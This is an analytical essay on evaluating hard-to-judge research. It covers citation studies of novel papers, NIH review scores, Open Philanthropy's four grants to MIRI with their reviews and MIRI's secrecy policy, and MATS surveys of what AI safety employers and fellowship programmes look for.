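Even if a novel project is funded and succeeds, the funder may not find out for years. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, examined 661,643 research articles from 2001, in every scientific discipline, and followed their citations. They counted an article as novel if it cited two journals that no article since 1980 had cited together, and rated it more novel if the journals belonged to distant parts of science. Only 11 percent of the articles were novel, and most of those made a single new pairing.

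Wang and colleagues illustrate the measure with a 2004 article by Winfried Denk and Heinz Horstmann, who had put a slicing machine inside an electron microscope to photograph a block of tissue, shave off a thin layer and photograph the next. The method helped revive the idea of mapping the brain's wiring. The article cited 19 journals, which make 171 possible pairs, and nine of the pairs were new, all because it cited one article from a materials science journal. Denk and Horstmann's article did not reach the top 1 percent of biology papers by citations until 2012. By then, even an HHMI scientist appointed in 2004 could have lost the appointment and used up the two years of tapering funding.

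According to a column on VoxEU, novel papers are less likely than others to be top cited in their first few years, and they pull significantly ahead only when citations are counted over at least nine years. They also tend to appear in less prestigious journals, and their extra citations come from other fields rather than their own. The long-run advantage is modest. In an earlier version of the analysis, summarised by Social Science Space (2016), the odds of reaching the top 1 percent by citations were 40 percent higher for a highly novel paper than for a comparable ordinary one. If ten in a thousand ordinary papers get there, about fourteen in a thousand highly novel ones do. The spread of citations was also 15 percent wider, because novel papers were more likely to end up at the bottom as well.

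The measure probably overstates the success of novel papers somewhat. To screen out trivial combinations, Wang and colleagues counted a new pair of journals only if a later paper used it again within three years. They therefore classed a paper as ordinary if nobody reused its new combination. They tested whether their main results held when they changed this rule, but under the original rule the novel group had already had some small success before the comparison began.

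A funder who reviews Owen after twelve months will usually see no results, whether he is right or wrong. Waiting longer helps, but nine years is a very long time in AI. In late 2017, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was a few months old. Paying after the fact involves the same delay, because someone still has to decide when enough time has passed to judge.

### What review scores do predict

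Reviewers can predict, on average, which funded grants will produce more. Danielle Li and Leila Agha linked the review scores of 137,215 R01 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 to the papers and patents that followed. They compared grants that the same committee had judged in the same year, and they adjusted for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, experience and institution. A score about ten percentile points worse was associated with 7 percent fewer papers, 15 percent fewer citations and 19 percent fewer papers in the top 1 percent. The difference was 22 percent for papers in the top 0.1 percent, so reviewers did best at spotting rare big successes.

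Reviewers' scores for biomedical grants only weakly predicted how often the resulting work was cited. The average grant led to 291 citations, and a score ten points worse was associated with about 45 fewer. The standard deviation across grants was 574, so two grants with identical scores could differ by hundreds of citations. The reviewers also showed no ability to screen out work that was rarely cited. Because the people who cite biomedical papers belong to the same community as the reviewers, some of the agreement between scores and citations may reflect shared taste.

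Li and Agha studied only funded projects, so they couldn't see what became of the rejected ones. They think it unlikely that the NIH systematically turns away high-potential work, because better scores went with more hits across the whole range. The medical school experiment doesn't contradict this result, because reviewers can rank most proposals sensibly and still mark down the most novel fifth. About 1 percent of the grants had scores that would normally have ruled them out, but NIH staff funded them anyway. Among these, however, worse scores went with more citations. The group is tiny, but the staff seem to have had good reasons for overruling the reviewers.

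Some funders use lotteries. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has chosen at random among eligible applications for its Explorer Grants since 2013. Drawing only from proposals that reviewers can't separate loses much less of the information that Li and Agha found in the scores than drawing from all applications would. It also saves the time reviewers would spend trying to rank those proposals, and gives an odd proposal the same chance as a familiar one. It wouldn't help Owen, though, because proposals like his fall below the funder's cutoff on average, and drawing one at random doesn't raise the average.

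### Research that leaves no papers

The medical school experiment measured success by reviewers' scores for written proposals. The other large studies counted papers and citations, and Li and Agha also counted patents. Citations are a crude measure even of published work. In a survey of 9,000 academics in 15 fields, more than half of the papers that respondents had cited had only a minor influence on them.

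Work like Owen's can be missed before citations are even considered, because Azoulay and colleagues counted only published flops. A biologist who spent four years establishing that a line of research was hopeless, and published nothing about it, would appear in their data as a scientist with fewer papers. If she warned three other laboratories and they dropped the idea too, their output might also dip for a year or two while they started other work. Her most useful work would then be recorded as a fall in productivity at four laboratories.

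## Open Philanthropy's grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Between 2016 and 2020, Open Philanthropy made four general support grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, known for its research on agent foundations. Before the first grant, Open Philanthropy had twelve people review MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy and MIRI then published much of what they thought, which makes this the best documented attempt to judge work like Owen's.

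MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and spent its early years explaining why advanced AI might be dangerous. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to technical research. By 2016 it had a budget of about $2 million a year. The problems it studied often fell outside established academic fields, so few outsiders had the background to judge its answers.

### The 2016 review

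MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months for Open Philanthropy to examine. Four concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to settle. A distant digit of pi is fixed, but someone who can't calculate it still has to judge how likely it is to be a 5. The fifth was about how a computer program can reason reliably about programs like itself.

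Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, so these weren't simply MIRI's five best results. It wanted to know what MIRI would gain by hiring more people, and to avoid older papers that Paul Christiano might have helped write, since he was now one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

The four technical advisers were Christiano and three other AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Two advisers reviewed each written paper. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student were outside reviewers. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result and wanted to keep it confidential, so it presented the result in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda, and talked with its staff many times. Finally, Dewey, Karnofsky, the advisers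 and Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, spent a day discussing what they had learned.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly little progress, and that agent foundations had little potential to reduce the risk from AI compared with other research it might fund. Most of the reviewers had found the papers "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The exception was the outside reviewer of the paper on self-reasoning programs, who thought that relatively few computer scientists could have done it. Open Philanthropy judged the output comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. Its advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially better.

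Open Philanthropy was less sure about the research's potential than about its progress so far. Some advisers thought a version of it could be very valuable if done well. But they strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, all leading AI systems rely on deep learning, so this condition looks much closer to being met.

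Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers.

The review took a lot of effort, but the decision involved a lot of money. With the figures used for Owen, knowing a project's value for certain would be worth about 7 percent of the grant, or $210,000 on a grant of $3 million. A hundred hours of Dewey's time and a set of expert reviews probably cost less than that. Few conceptual researchers ask for $3 million, so few can expect such a careful review.

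### Why MIRI still got $500,000

Open Philanthropy thought one could make a case for giving MIRI any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose an amount similar to what it expected to give good academic researchers in the area, to signal its attitude to MIRI. It gave several reasons for not choosing zero.

One reason for the grant was Open Philanthropy's doubt about its own verdict on MIRI's research. MIRI had worked on AI risk for many years when few others did, and clearly qualified judges were hard to find. Christiano had thought about the subject for longer than the other advisers and was generally the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem better and so see more clearly how the research could help, but his earlier collaboration with MIRI could also have made him more sympathetic.

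Open Philanthropy also expected the grant to increase the number of thoughtful safety researchers without drawing many away from better jobs. It valued having some people in the field who were unusually pessimistic and looked for ways that standard approaches could fail. That is a reason to fund research that finds such failures, even when the funder doubts the researchers' own solutions. MIRI might also improve, since its research programme was young and some of its staff had begun a second agenda closer to mainstream machine learning.

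Other reasons for funding MIRI were based on its past work. It had inspired or helped other useful researchers and given early support to two organisations that Open Philanthropy later funded. Most importantly, it had written publicly and in depth about the value alignment problem as early as 2001, when very few others were paying attention. The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for this.

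This part of the grant was close to retroactive funding. The early writing was conceptual research, and it took about fifteen years for a large funder to reward it. By then, many able people were working on the problem, so nobody had to judge whether it deserved attention. There was no comparable evidence for the value of MIRI's theorems.

The remaining reasons for funding MIRI were more practical. MIRI could use new money quickly and shared Open Philanthropy's values, and Open Philanthropy thought it owed MIRI's senior staff something for the lot of time they had spent on the review. But Open Philanthropy worried that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, and that MIRI had little contact with academia and very little practical experience with machine learning.

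Most of these reasons would have held even if all five results had been worthless. The grant is therefore weaker evidence about agent foundations than a headline of "$500,000 for MIRI" might suggest.

### What MIRI predicted

Before sending out the papers, Beckstead asked MIRI how it expected the reviewers to react and which reactions should count as evidence. He also invited MIRI to tell him if the exercise was a waste of time and to suggest a better one. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, later published his forecasts in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). He warned that he hadn't thought hard about the numbers.

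| Paper | Soares's forecast for outside reviewers (bad / middling / good) | Actual response |
|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% / 60% / 20% | Unexcited, though one reviewer liked the general area |
| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | 35% / 57% / 8% | Little that was new, and gaps in the proof |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed |
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 25% / 65% / 10% | Technically impressive |

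Soares was broadly right about the first two papers and too pessimistic about the last. He had also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers called the result in "Asymptotic Convergence" incorrect. One reviewer wrote that the proofs had several problems and didn't establish the result, but suspected that considerable effort could repair them. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague published clarifications.

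More importantly, according to Open Philanthropy, MIRI also predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, had explained before the reviews why good work might look unimpressive. He thought progress in AI safety mostly meant understanding the problem more clearly. His example was utility indifference, an attempt to make an AI system not care whether people switch it off. The first proposal completely failed, but anyone who knew about it could see that the problem was still open and would be less likely to make the same mistake. Yudkowsky expected the methods that eventually worked to have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long, that would seem obvious to a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years. He often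 saw a complicated proof as a sign that MIRI was still confused.

If Yudkowsky was right, reviewers who asked how hard a result was to obtain could easily undervalue the best work. But many simple ideas really are obvious. A funder could instead ask other researchers whether they had dropped a bad plan after reading MIRI's work, which is the effect he described.

### Whether a review could have told the difference

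MIRI's warning reduces what a funder can learn from the outside reviews. Suppose a funder thought there was a 50 percent chance that MIRI had made substantial progress. Soares believed it had, but gave each paper only an 8 to 25 percent chance of a good outside review. Suppose, then, that reviewers would be unimpressed 80 percent of the time if MIRI had made progress and 90 percent of the time if it had not. Unfavorable reviews would then lower the funder's estimate only from 50 to 47 percent.

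The technical advisers' opinions should count for more. Soares thought they had a 45 percent chance of seeing "Inductive Coherence" as good progress on MIRI's own terms. If that chance would have been 10 percent without real progress, one unimpressed adviser lowers the probability of real progress from 50 to 38 percent. More unimpressed advisers would lower it further, but by less than if their judgments were independent, because they might all misunderstand the work in the same way. The 10 percent figure is a guess, but the review would be informative with any similar number.

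A group that had made no progress could have given the same warning as MIRI, so the warning helps a funder only if the funder knows what would look different if the group were right. Beckstead's invitation gave MIRI a chance to propose such a test. In his published answer, Soares gave probabilities but no alternative test, and Open Philanthropy couldn't find a compelling one either.

Soares said he would be very surprised if an adviser claimed to understand both the result in "Inductive Coherence" and exactly why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty, and still thought the result had no bearing on the problem. A funder could have built the review around that statement by having each adviser explain MIRI's reasoning until Soares agreed with the explanation, and only then judge the result. This would have caught at least some misunderstandings. Halfway through the process, Dewey wrote down what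 he had gathered, and Soares found that many ideas he thought he had conveyed had come across quite differently.

The choice of papers also made the review less useful. Soares agreed that neither "Inductive Coherence" nor "Asymptotic Convergence" was very compelling alone. He had considered them a single result because he was interested in the conflict between their simple methods, but separate reviewers each saw only half of it. A stronger result followed, which Open Philanthropy had only as a private presentation. An outside review six months later could have covered the finished paper on that result.

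Some of the disagreement, however, had little to do with the papers. One adviser had studied the problem of self-trust in logical systems in detail and doubted it would be a serious problem for practical AI. Soares agreed with most of this. He traced the dispute to two other questions: how hard it would be to align a very capable system without understanding in principle how it reasons, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI people built first. Checking proofs could not answer either question, so a reviewer could think the mathematics excellent and still reject the grant because they expected deep learning to produce advanced AI first.

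Critics of MIRI thought Dewey could hardly have given its agenda a fairer hearing. He spent 100 hours on it and remained unconvinced, and he later put his confidence that such work would be very helpful at about 10 percent. If research can't persuade a willing and technically able reader in that time, it will also have trouble persuading the engineers who would have to use it. That seems a stronger objection than any in the outside reviews. MIRI (2016) called the reviewers' criticisms reasonable, but remained more confident than the reviewers were that the papers had been steps in the right direction. It acknowledged that it might have explained its work poorly, or that the papers alone might not show why the results mattered.

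### Logical induction

The next result was logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. It handles two problems that earlier papers had treated separately. "Inductive Coherence" dealt with logical relationships between claims. For example, a digit of pi can't be both a 3 and a 5, so the probabilities of those two claims shouldn't add up to more than 1. "Asymptotic Convergence" dealt with patterns. Someone who has seen many digits of pi should come to think that an unseen digit is as likely to be a 3 as a 5, even without a proof that the digits are evenly spread.

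The system works like a betting market. A share in a mathematical claim pays $1 if the claim turns out to be true, and the share's price is the probability the system gives the claim. If the market keeps pricing "this digit is a 5" at 15 cents for one distant digit after another, and about a tenth of them turn out to be 5s, a trader who sells these shares gains an average of about 5 cents per share. If the market prices "this digit is a 3" and "this digit is a 5" at 60 cents each for the same digit, a trader can sell both for $1.20 and never pay out more than $1.

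A logical inductor sets its prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Both of the mistakes above would allow such profits, so the system must eventually stop making them, along with any other mistake that a fast enough trader could exploit. The algorithm prevents these profits by simulating a growing collection of traders and choosing prices at which their combined bets gain almost nothing.

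Logical induction is far too slow for practical use, and in 2018 Soares said that machine-learning researchers weren't using it and weren't meant to. He thought it mattered because it was a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, and a few years earlier nobody could write one down. He still called it only a partial answer.

### The 2017 grant and its anonymous reviewer

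In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy had received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and generally regarded in the field as outstanding. Before this, it had found nobody with comparable credentials who was similarly excited about MIRI's research. It had also made more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

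After weighing its advisers' opinions, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical that MIRI's research was valuable. But it thought there was now a much stronger case that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

A funder can consistently believe both. Suppose MIRI's research would be worth 200, in the units used for Owen, if it succeeded and nothing otherwise. With a 5 percent chance of success, its expected value is 10, below the cutoff of 14. With a 10 percent chance, its expected value is 20, so the funder should pay even though it still thinks the research will probably fail. One review can easily move a probability from 5 to 10 percent. The weakness is the figure of 200, because nobody knew what success would be worth and a logical induction paper couldn't establish it.

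One reviewer's enthusiasm is also weaker evidence if the funder asked many people. If each outstanding researcher has a 5 percent chance of loving a result that leads nowhere, a funder who asks twenty of them has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one admirer. Praise from the first person asked is much better evidence. Open Philanthropy said it had previously failed to find such a reviewer, but did not say how widely it had looked.

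A philosopher of science who uses the name Dunja objected to the decision in a forum post, *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy*. She pointed out that Open Philanthropy had explained the $500,000 grant at length but had given only a very short explanation for one more than seven times as large. When she asked for its criteria, Open Philanthropy replied that it had relied largely on the expert's reasoning and didn't have permission to share that reasoning or the expert's name. She thought a funder should rely on a panel, examine the applicant's methods and publication record, and invite competing proposals. She also noted that no peer-reviewed journal had published the logical induction paper in the two years since it appeared online.

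The last point is weak evidence, since even good theoretical alignment papers are hard to publish. Her request for a panel is more persuasive, but Open Philanthropy had already used one. That panel saw weaker work and was unimpressed, and one person then liked the better work very much. A second panel reviewing the finished paper would have shown whether other experts agreed. With $3.75 million at stake, Open Philanthropy could have afforded one and published anonymous reviews, as it did in 2016.

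MIRI's other work that year was becoming harder to assess. *AI Safety Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, an annual survey for donors by Ben Hoskin, who writes as Larks, noted that several achievements MIRI had named for 2017 were posts on a specialist website. MIRI looked more productive than in 2016 if those posts were counted, but 2017 looked like a poor year if only papers were. Hoskin decided to wait for papers. Otherwise, he thought, MIRI might do a lot of valuable work that was "increasingly illegible from the outside".

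### Research behind closed doors

In November 2018 MIRI went much further, announcing in *2018 Update* (Soares 2018) that it would keep most new results private unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. The policy mainly affected research directions that MIRI had begun pursuing in 2017. These involved writing software to test its ideas and looking for a new way to build AI systems that would be easier to understand than ones trained by today's methods.

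Soares described the aim as "deconfusion", or reaching the point where people can think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He compared MIRI's current research to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who recorded his many discoveries about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later reduced those discoveries to a few equations. Soares thought most scientists could wait for MIRI's equivalent of those equations, and that writing up half-formed ideas for them would slow MIRI down when it was in a hurry.

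He also feared that a better understanding of AI could help people build dangerous systems sooner. He thought MIRI should share its results widely if they were like interval arithmetic, which gives guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the errors in a calculation and doesn't make computers any faster. But they might instead be like probability theory, which helped people discover modern machine learning, a use nobody could easily have predicted from the early mathematics. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind of result it would get.

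The third reason came from experience. Some MIRI researchers had noticed that they avoided ideas that might be dangerous to publish. They reported thinking more freely at MIRI retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group, because they could have an idea first and worry about its consequences later.

These reasons are sensible, but they justify different degrees of secrecy. A researcher who wants to save time on writing can still show rough notes to an interested colleague. The fear of helping AI developers justifies keeping results from the public, but hardly from a trusted reviewer who agrees to keep them confidential. Only the third reason counts against showing the work to anyone at all, and researchers could address much of that concern by waiting a few months before sharing it.

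Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would get less useful criticism, find it harder to recruit, and have more trouble raising money because donors couldn't see what they were supporting. He said MIRI hadn't adopted the policy years earlier because of these drawbacks, and could do so now partly because money was less of a constraint. Open Philanthropy's long grant had presumably helped with that. Its support therefore made it easier for MIRI to stop offering an "easier-to-evaluate case" for the research, which the funder had hoped in 2016 to see within two years.

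MIRI started its annual fundraiser four days after the announcement. It raised $946,981 from 345 donors (MIRI 2018), passing its first target of $500,000 but missing its second of $1.2 million. Donations vary for many reasons, so the total doesn't show how much the policy cost MIRI.

Hoskin found the policy very awkward. He didn't want MIRI to publish something dangerous just to please donors, and he thought secret research might be necessary. But MIRI might also be silent because it had found nothing worth publishing, or because its researchers enjoyed believing that they had exciting secrets. If donors paid anyone who claimed to have important secrets, they would attract charlatans, and if they refused, they would reward people for revealing things they shouldn't. He suggested, among other things, that large donors read the private work and vouch for it to everyone else. He knew of no such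 arrangement at MIRI.

Some of MIRI's defenders replied that little had changed. Only a handful of outsiders had engaged seriously with its research when it was public, and most of them had doubted it would work but could not prove it wouldn't. A mathematician whom MIRI funded argued that donors could still judge an organisation by its published work and treat the private research as a cost, like administration. This works if the published work is good enough to justify the whole budget, but Hoskin found almost nothing to count for 2018.

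### The 2019 and 2020 grants

By this time, Open Philanthropy had changed how it set the size of its grants to MIRI. *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a small group of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers who decided how to divide a budget among several large grantees. Members read material from each organisation, met to discuss it, and each proposed a division of the money. Open Philanthropy then averaged the proposals. The committee was only partly independent of Open Philanthropy, which called its members "close-in people".

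Averaging lets a single enthusiast get a project funded. If one of five members wants to give it $10 million and the other four nothing, the project gets $2 million, whereas a majority vote would give it nothing. Open Philanthropy chose this method to leave room for individual judgement. It helps research that only a few people can appreciate, but it also funds projects whose supporters are mistaken, and the more extreme a member's enthusiasm, the more it raises the grant.

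Open Philanthropy said it wanted the committee because it had struggled to understand its larger grantees well enough to oversee them, and because it believed individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had looked into those grantees. A donor who gave to MIRI because Open Philanthropy did was probably relying on less scrutiny than they thought.

The committee's first grant to MIRI came in 2019. MIRI (2019) announced it as $2,112,500 over two years, and Open Philanthropy added more that November, for a final total of $2,652,500 according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. In April 2020, MIRI (2020) announced another $7,703,750 over two years, its largest grant up to then. About $1.46 million was to come through a partnership with Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. Open Philanthropy later ended the partnership, and other funders covered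 his share.

| Year | Amount | What mainly determined it |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | Staff judgement after the long review |
| 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | One very positive review, and less concern about appearing to endorse MIRI |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | The average of the committee's proposals |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | The average of the committee's proposals |

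The four grants total about $14.6 million, more than half of it from the last grant. Counting the money still due from 2019, MIRI expected Open Philanthropy to cover roughly 60 percent of its budget for 2020 and 2021.

Open Philanthropy wrote its longest explanation for its smallest grant. For the largest, it wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that the committee had set the amount. It didn't disclose how members had voted or whether any of them had seen the private research. In 2016 it had said that it probably wouldn't keep renewing its support after two or three years without a stronger case for the research. The 2017 review provided some of that case, but Open Philanthropy published nothing comparable before giving twice as much in 2020.

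The committee may have had good reasons. Its members knew MIRI's staff and may have valued MIRI's influence on other researchers, as Open Philanthropy had in 2016. They may also have had more money to spend, which would lower the cutoff for funding. But an outsider can't tell whether they had recognised good research or trusted the people doing it. Open Philanthropy ended the committee in February 2022.

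### What became of the research

MIRI had already reported that its progress in 2019 was slower than it had expected. In December 2020, eight months after MIRI announced its largest grant, Soares wrote that the research it had started in 2017 had largely failed. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in the research to keep it as MIRI's main effort. He didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

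The failure of the newer research only partly vindicates the reviewers of 2016, who had judged agent foundations. But the two lines of research were closely related, and Soares had said in 2018 that anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either. The failure also doesn't prove that the grants were mistakes, because Open Philanthropy had thought in 2017 that MIRI's research would probably fail, and a funder that backs unlikely projects has to expect that most won't succeed.

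MIRI deserves credit for announcing the failure, since hardly anyone outside the organization could have established it. Other researchers learned that MIRI had given up on an approach, but because the work was private, most of them had seen too little of it to work out why or to avoid repeating it. The argument that writing up the research would slow progress was much weaker once MIRI had abandoned the work, though the fear of helping AI developers might still have applied.

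MIRI's leaders became increasingly pessimistic about solving alignment in time. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, and would try to persuade governments to agree to halt the development of AI more capable than people. This was a return to explaining the danger of advanced AI, which even the sceptical advisers of 2016 had agreed was worth rewarding. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes the case to general readers. By 2026 MIRI staff were also helping to evaluate other people's grant applications.

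## What employers and training programmes ask of researchers

Few newcomers will get the 100 hours of attention that Daniel Dewey gave MIRI. The people who judge them are mostly hiring managers and training programme staff, and anyone they turn down may never ask a foundation for money. Training programmes do much of the work of finding people like Owen, whom the multitask model assumed had already been found.

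### Whom safety teams wanted to hire in 2024

MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors, wanted to know which skills employers were short of. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people in the winter and spring of 2024, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders. Each interview lasted between 30 minutes and two hours, and all the interviewees spoke anonymously.

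The study sorts safety researchers into three types. Connectors link theory and experiment. Most of them can run experiments, but they choose which ones to run on the basis of their own theoretical ideas. Paul Christiano is one of the examples. Iterators run one experiment after another and use each result to decide what to try next. Chris Olah, who also advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI, is on this list. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful managing people and projects. Different employers wanted different types:

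| Employer | First priority | Second priority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research, according to its funders | Iterators | Connectors |

The company teams had a long backlog of experiments. Small organisations had usually formed around one connector's idea and needed people to test it more than people with other ideas. As organisations approached 20 staff, they ran short of managers. Funders of independent researchers thought they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals within a few promising directions and fewer speculative new agendas. Universities rated connectors more highly than the companies or small organisations did, but they also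 mainly wanted iterators.

When asked whether their organisation could use another "big ideas" guy, one interviewee said the ideas would have to be really good, because plenty of idea guys didn't have good ones. Most organisations would still have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a strong record of useful ideas.

Owen would have had a harder time than a connector. The study favours theory with a strong basis in experiments, and according to a footnote, there were few openings for other kinds of theoretical work.

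The rankings are the MATS team's own summary and don't include a count of how many interviewees held each view. A commenter from Anthropic's interpretability team objected that its most important hire was a manager. A study author replied that each manager makes room for five to ten more iterators, so a team can badly need one manager and still need far more iterators.

Another commenter raised a more serious problem, comparing asking an organisation how many connectors it needs to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A team that already has an agenda has little use for a second one, however much the second might be worth to the field. The study is therefore good evidence about where a researcher could find a job in 2024, but hardly any evidence about which research was most valuable. It also deliberately covers little of what new organisations would need, and connectors tend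 to found those organisations.

### Why connectors are hard to pick

Employers can often identify a good iterator from a CV. If two postdocs have spent equally long in academia and one has produced many more papers or code contributions of similar quality, yams and colleagues consider that one the better iterator. If two applicants get the same score on a programming test, they prefer the faster one. They know of no such shortcut for assessing connectors. A few interviewees thought intelligence or programming tests would be enough, but the most widely accepted method was for several experts to talk with the candidate at length, usually over a period of weeks.

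Training connectors is hard for a similar reason. They learn to reason about AI safety by doing it, preferably in conversation with experts, who have little time and are hard for outsiders to reach. Training many people like this, "with few outputs along the way", is very costly, whereas someone with proven technical ability can become a useful iterator fairly quickly.

MATS responded by favouring iterators in its admissions, which was a defensible choice. Ten weeks is too short to turn a beginner into a researcher, so MATS looked for applicants who were already 90 percent of the way to being one, and it had much better evidence about iterators. MATS was in a similar position to the funder choosing between Ruth and Owen. But it also concluded that judging connectors by their short-term output would harm their development, and that the programme should work more like a residency than a bootcamp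 for them.

### What had changed by the end of 2025

MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Technical teams still preferred iterators, and demand for amplifiers was growing. But most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, because they thought AI would do more of the day-to-day experimental work. Interviewees in 2024 had made conflicting predictions about future needs.

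This forecast doesn't help a connector who needs a job now. If connectors take years to train, those whom employers expect to want at the end of 2027 should already be in training, but each employer has a reason to let someone else pay for it. It is also unclear how reliable such forecasts are. When a commenter asked how well the 2024 study had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked.

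The newer interviews are more encouraging about what counts as evidence. Senior researchers had little time to supervise, so employers needed to avoid hiring mistakes. They gave most weight to having worked with the candidate, or hearing from a trusted colleague who had, and found this more informative than publications. A recommendation from a respected mentor who had argued with Owen for ten weeks could therefore help him more than a paper. Interviewees wanted mentors to give every fellow a standard assessment covering speed, communication, independence and research taste, which is the ability to pick promising problems.

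All this depends on meeting the right people. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article from the news site Transformer. It quotes Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen people for a new team and found it much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet "a random person from the internet". Owen needs someone to introduce him, but Ruth does not, because a stranger can inspect her benchmark.

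### What the programmes ask for at the end

*Introducing the OpenAI Safety Fellowship* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a pilot programme for outside researchers, running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce a substantial research output, "such as a paper, benchmark, or dataset", and these examples are close to a list of legible outputs. It is especially interested in "empirically grounded" work. Owen could apply, but he would probably have to propose something other than another memo.

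Some other programmes suit him better. MATS has a theory track and opened applications for a longer Residency in August 2026. PIBBSS brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety.

| Programme | Length | What it selects on | What it asks for at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Just under five months | Research ability, technical judgement and execution, with references | A substantial output, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset |
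| MATS theory track | Ten weeks | Mathematical maturity, independence and clear writing, ideally with a sample | A paper, technical report, conceptual write-up or formal result |
| PIBBSS fellowship | About three months | Research experience at doctoral level or similar, a personal statement and interviews | A presentation at a symposium |
| MATS Residency | 6 to 24 months | A substantial body of earlier work, which may be unpublished or confidential | A substantial body of "reviewable work" |

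The MATS theory track includes agent foundations and the moral status of AI systems, and its fellows mostly do pen-and-paper work and proofs. Owen's memo would count as a conceptual write-up in this track. Abram Demski, who leads a group on agent foundations, aims to settle each fellow's topic by the second week, which leaves only eight weeks for the research. MATS acknowledges that theory usually takes longer than experiments and expects many fellows to keep refining their results afterwards.

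PIBBSS will hold its next fellowship in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. It takes philosophers, ecologists and physicists, among others, and doesn't require them to arrive with a project. Asking fellows for a talk is less demanding than asking for a paper, and they can give a good talk about why an approach failed. Programmes can also separate learning from producing research. The organisation Iliad offered a taught month in London, mainly for mathematicians and theoretical physicists, and a separate three-month fellowship for mentored research. *Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship* still described those three months as enough time to generate "substantial research outputs".

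The MATS Residency looks most like the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's appointments, which give biologists time to produce results. Residents may take calculated risks "without fear of unconventional outcomes", and one track is for people founding new research agendas. But the residency too is only for people who have already proved themselves, usually by finishing projects, and it accepts at most 30 a year.

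There are sensible reasons for these demands. Researchers learn to finish projects by working to deadlines, and their next employer can read the results. Programmes also have to satisfy their donors. MATS advertises that 75 percent of its alumni from before 2026 work in the field, and that its researchers have produced more than 215 publications with over 17,000 citations.

### From one project to the next

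Training programmes can admit beginners who show promise, but later employers can look at the work those people finished. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship in which each fellow works on an empirical project and aims for a public output such as a paper. USC Viterbi's careers notice *Apply Today* (2026) lists strong Python programming as the main technical requirement for the round that starts in January 2027, with no doctorate or publications required. Over 80 percent of fellows in one earlier cohort produced papers, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* page, and Anthropic says it later hired over 35 percent of past fellows full-time. A fellow can therefore start with no publications and leave four months later with a paper and perhaps a job, provided the project fits into that time.

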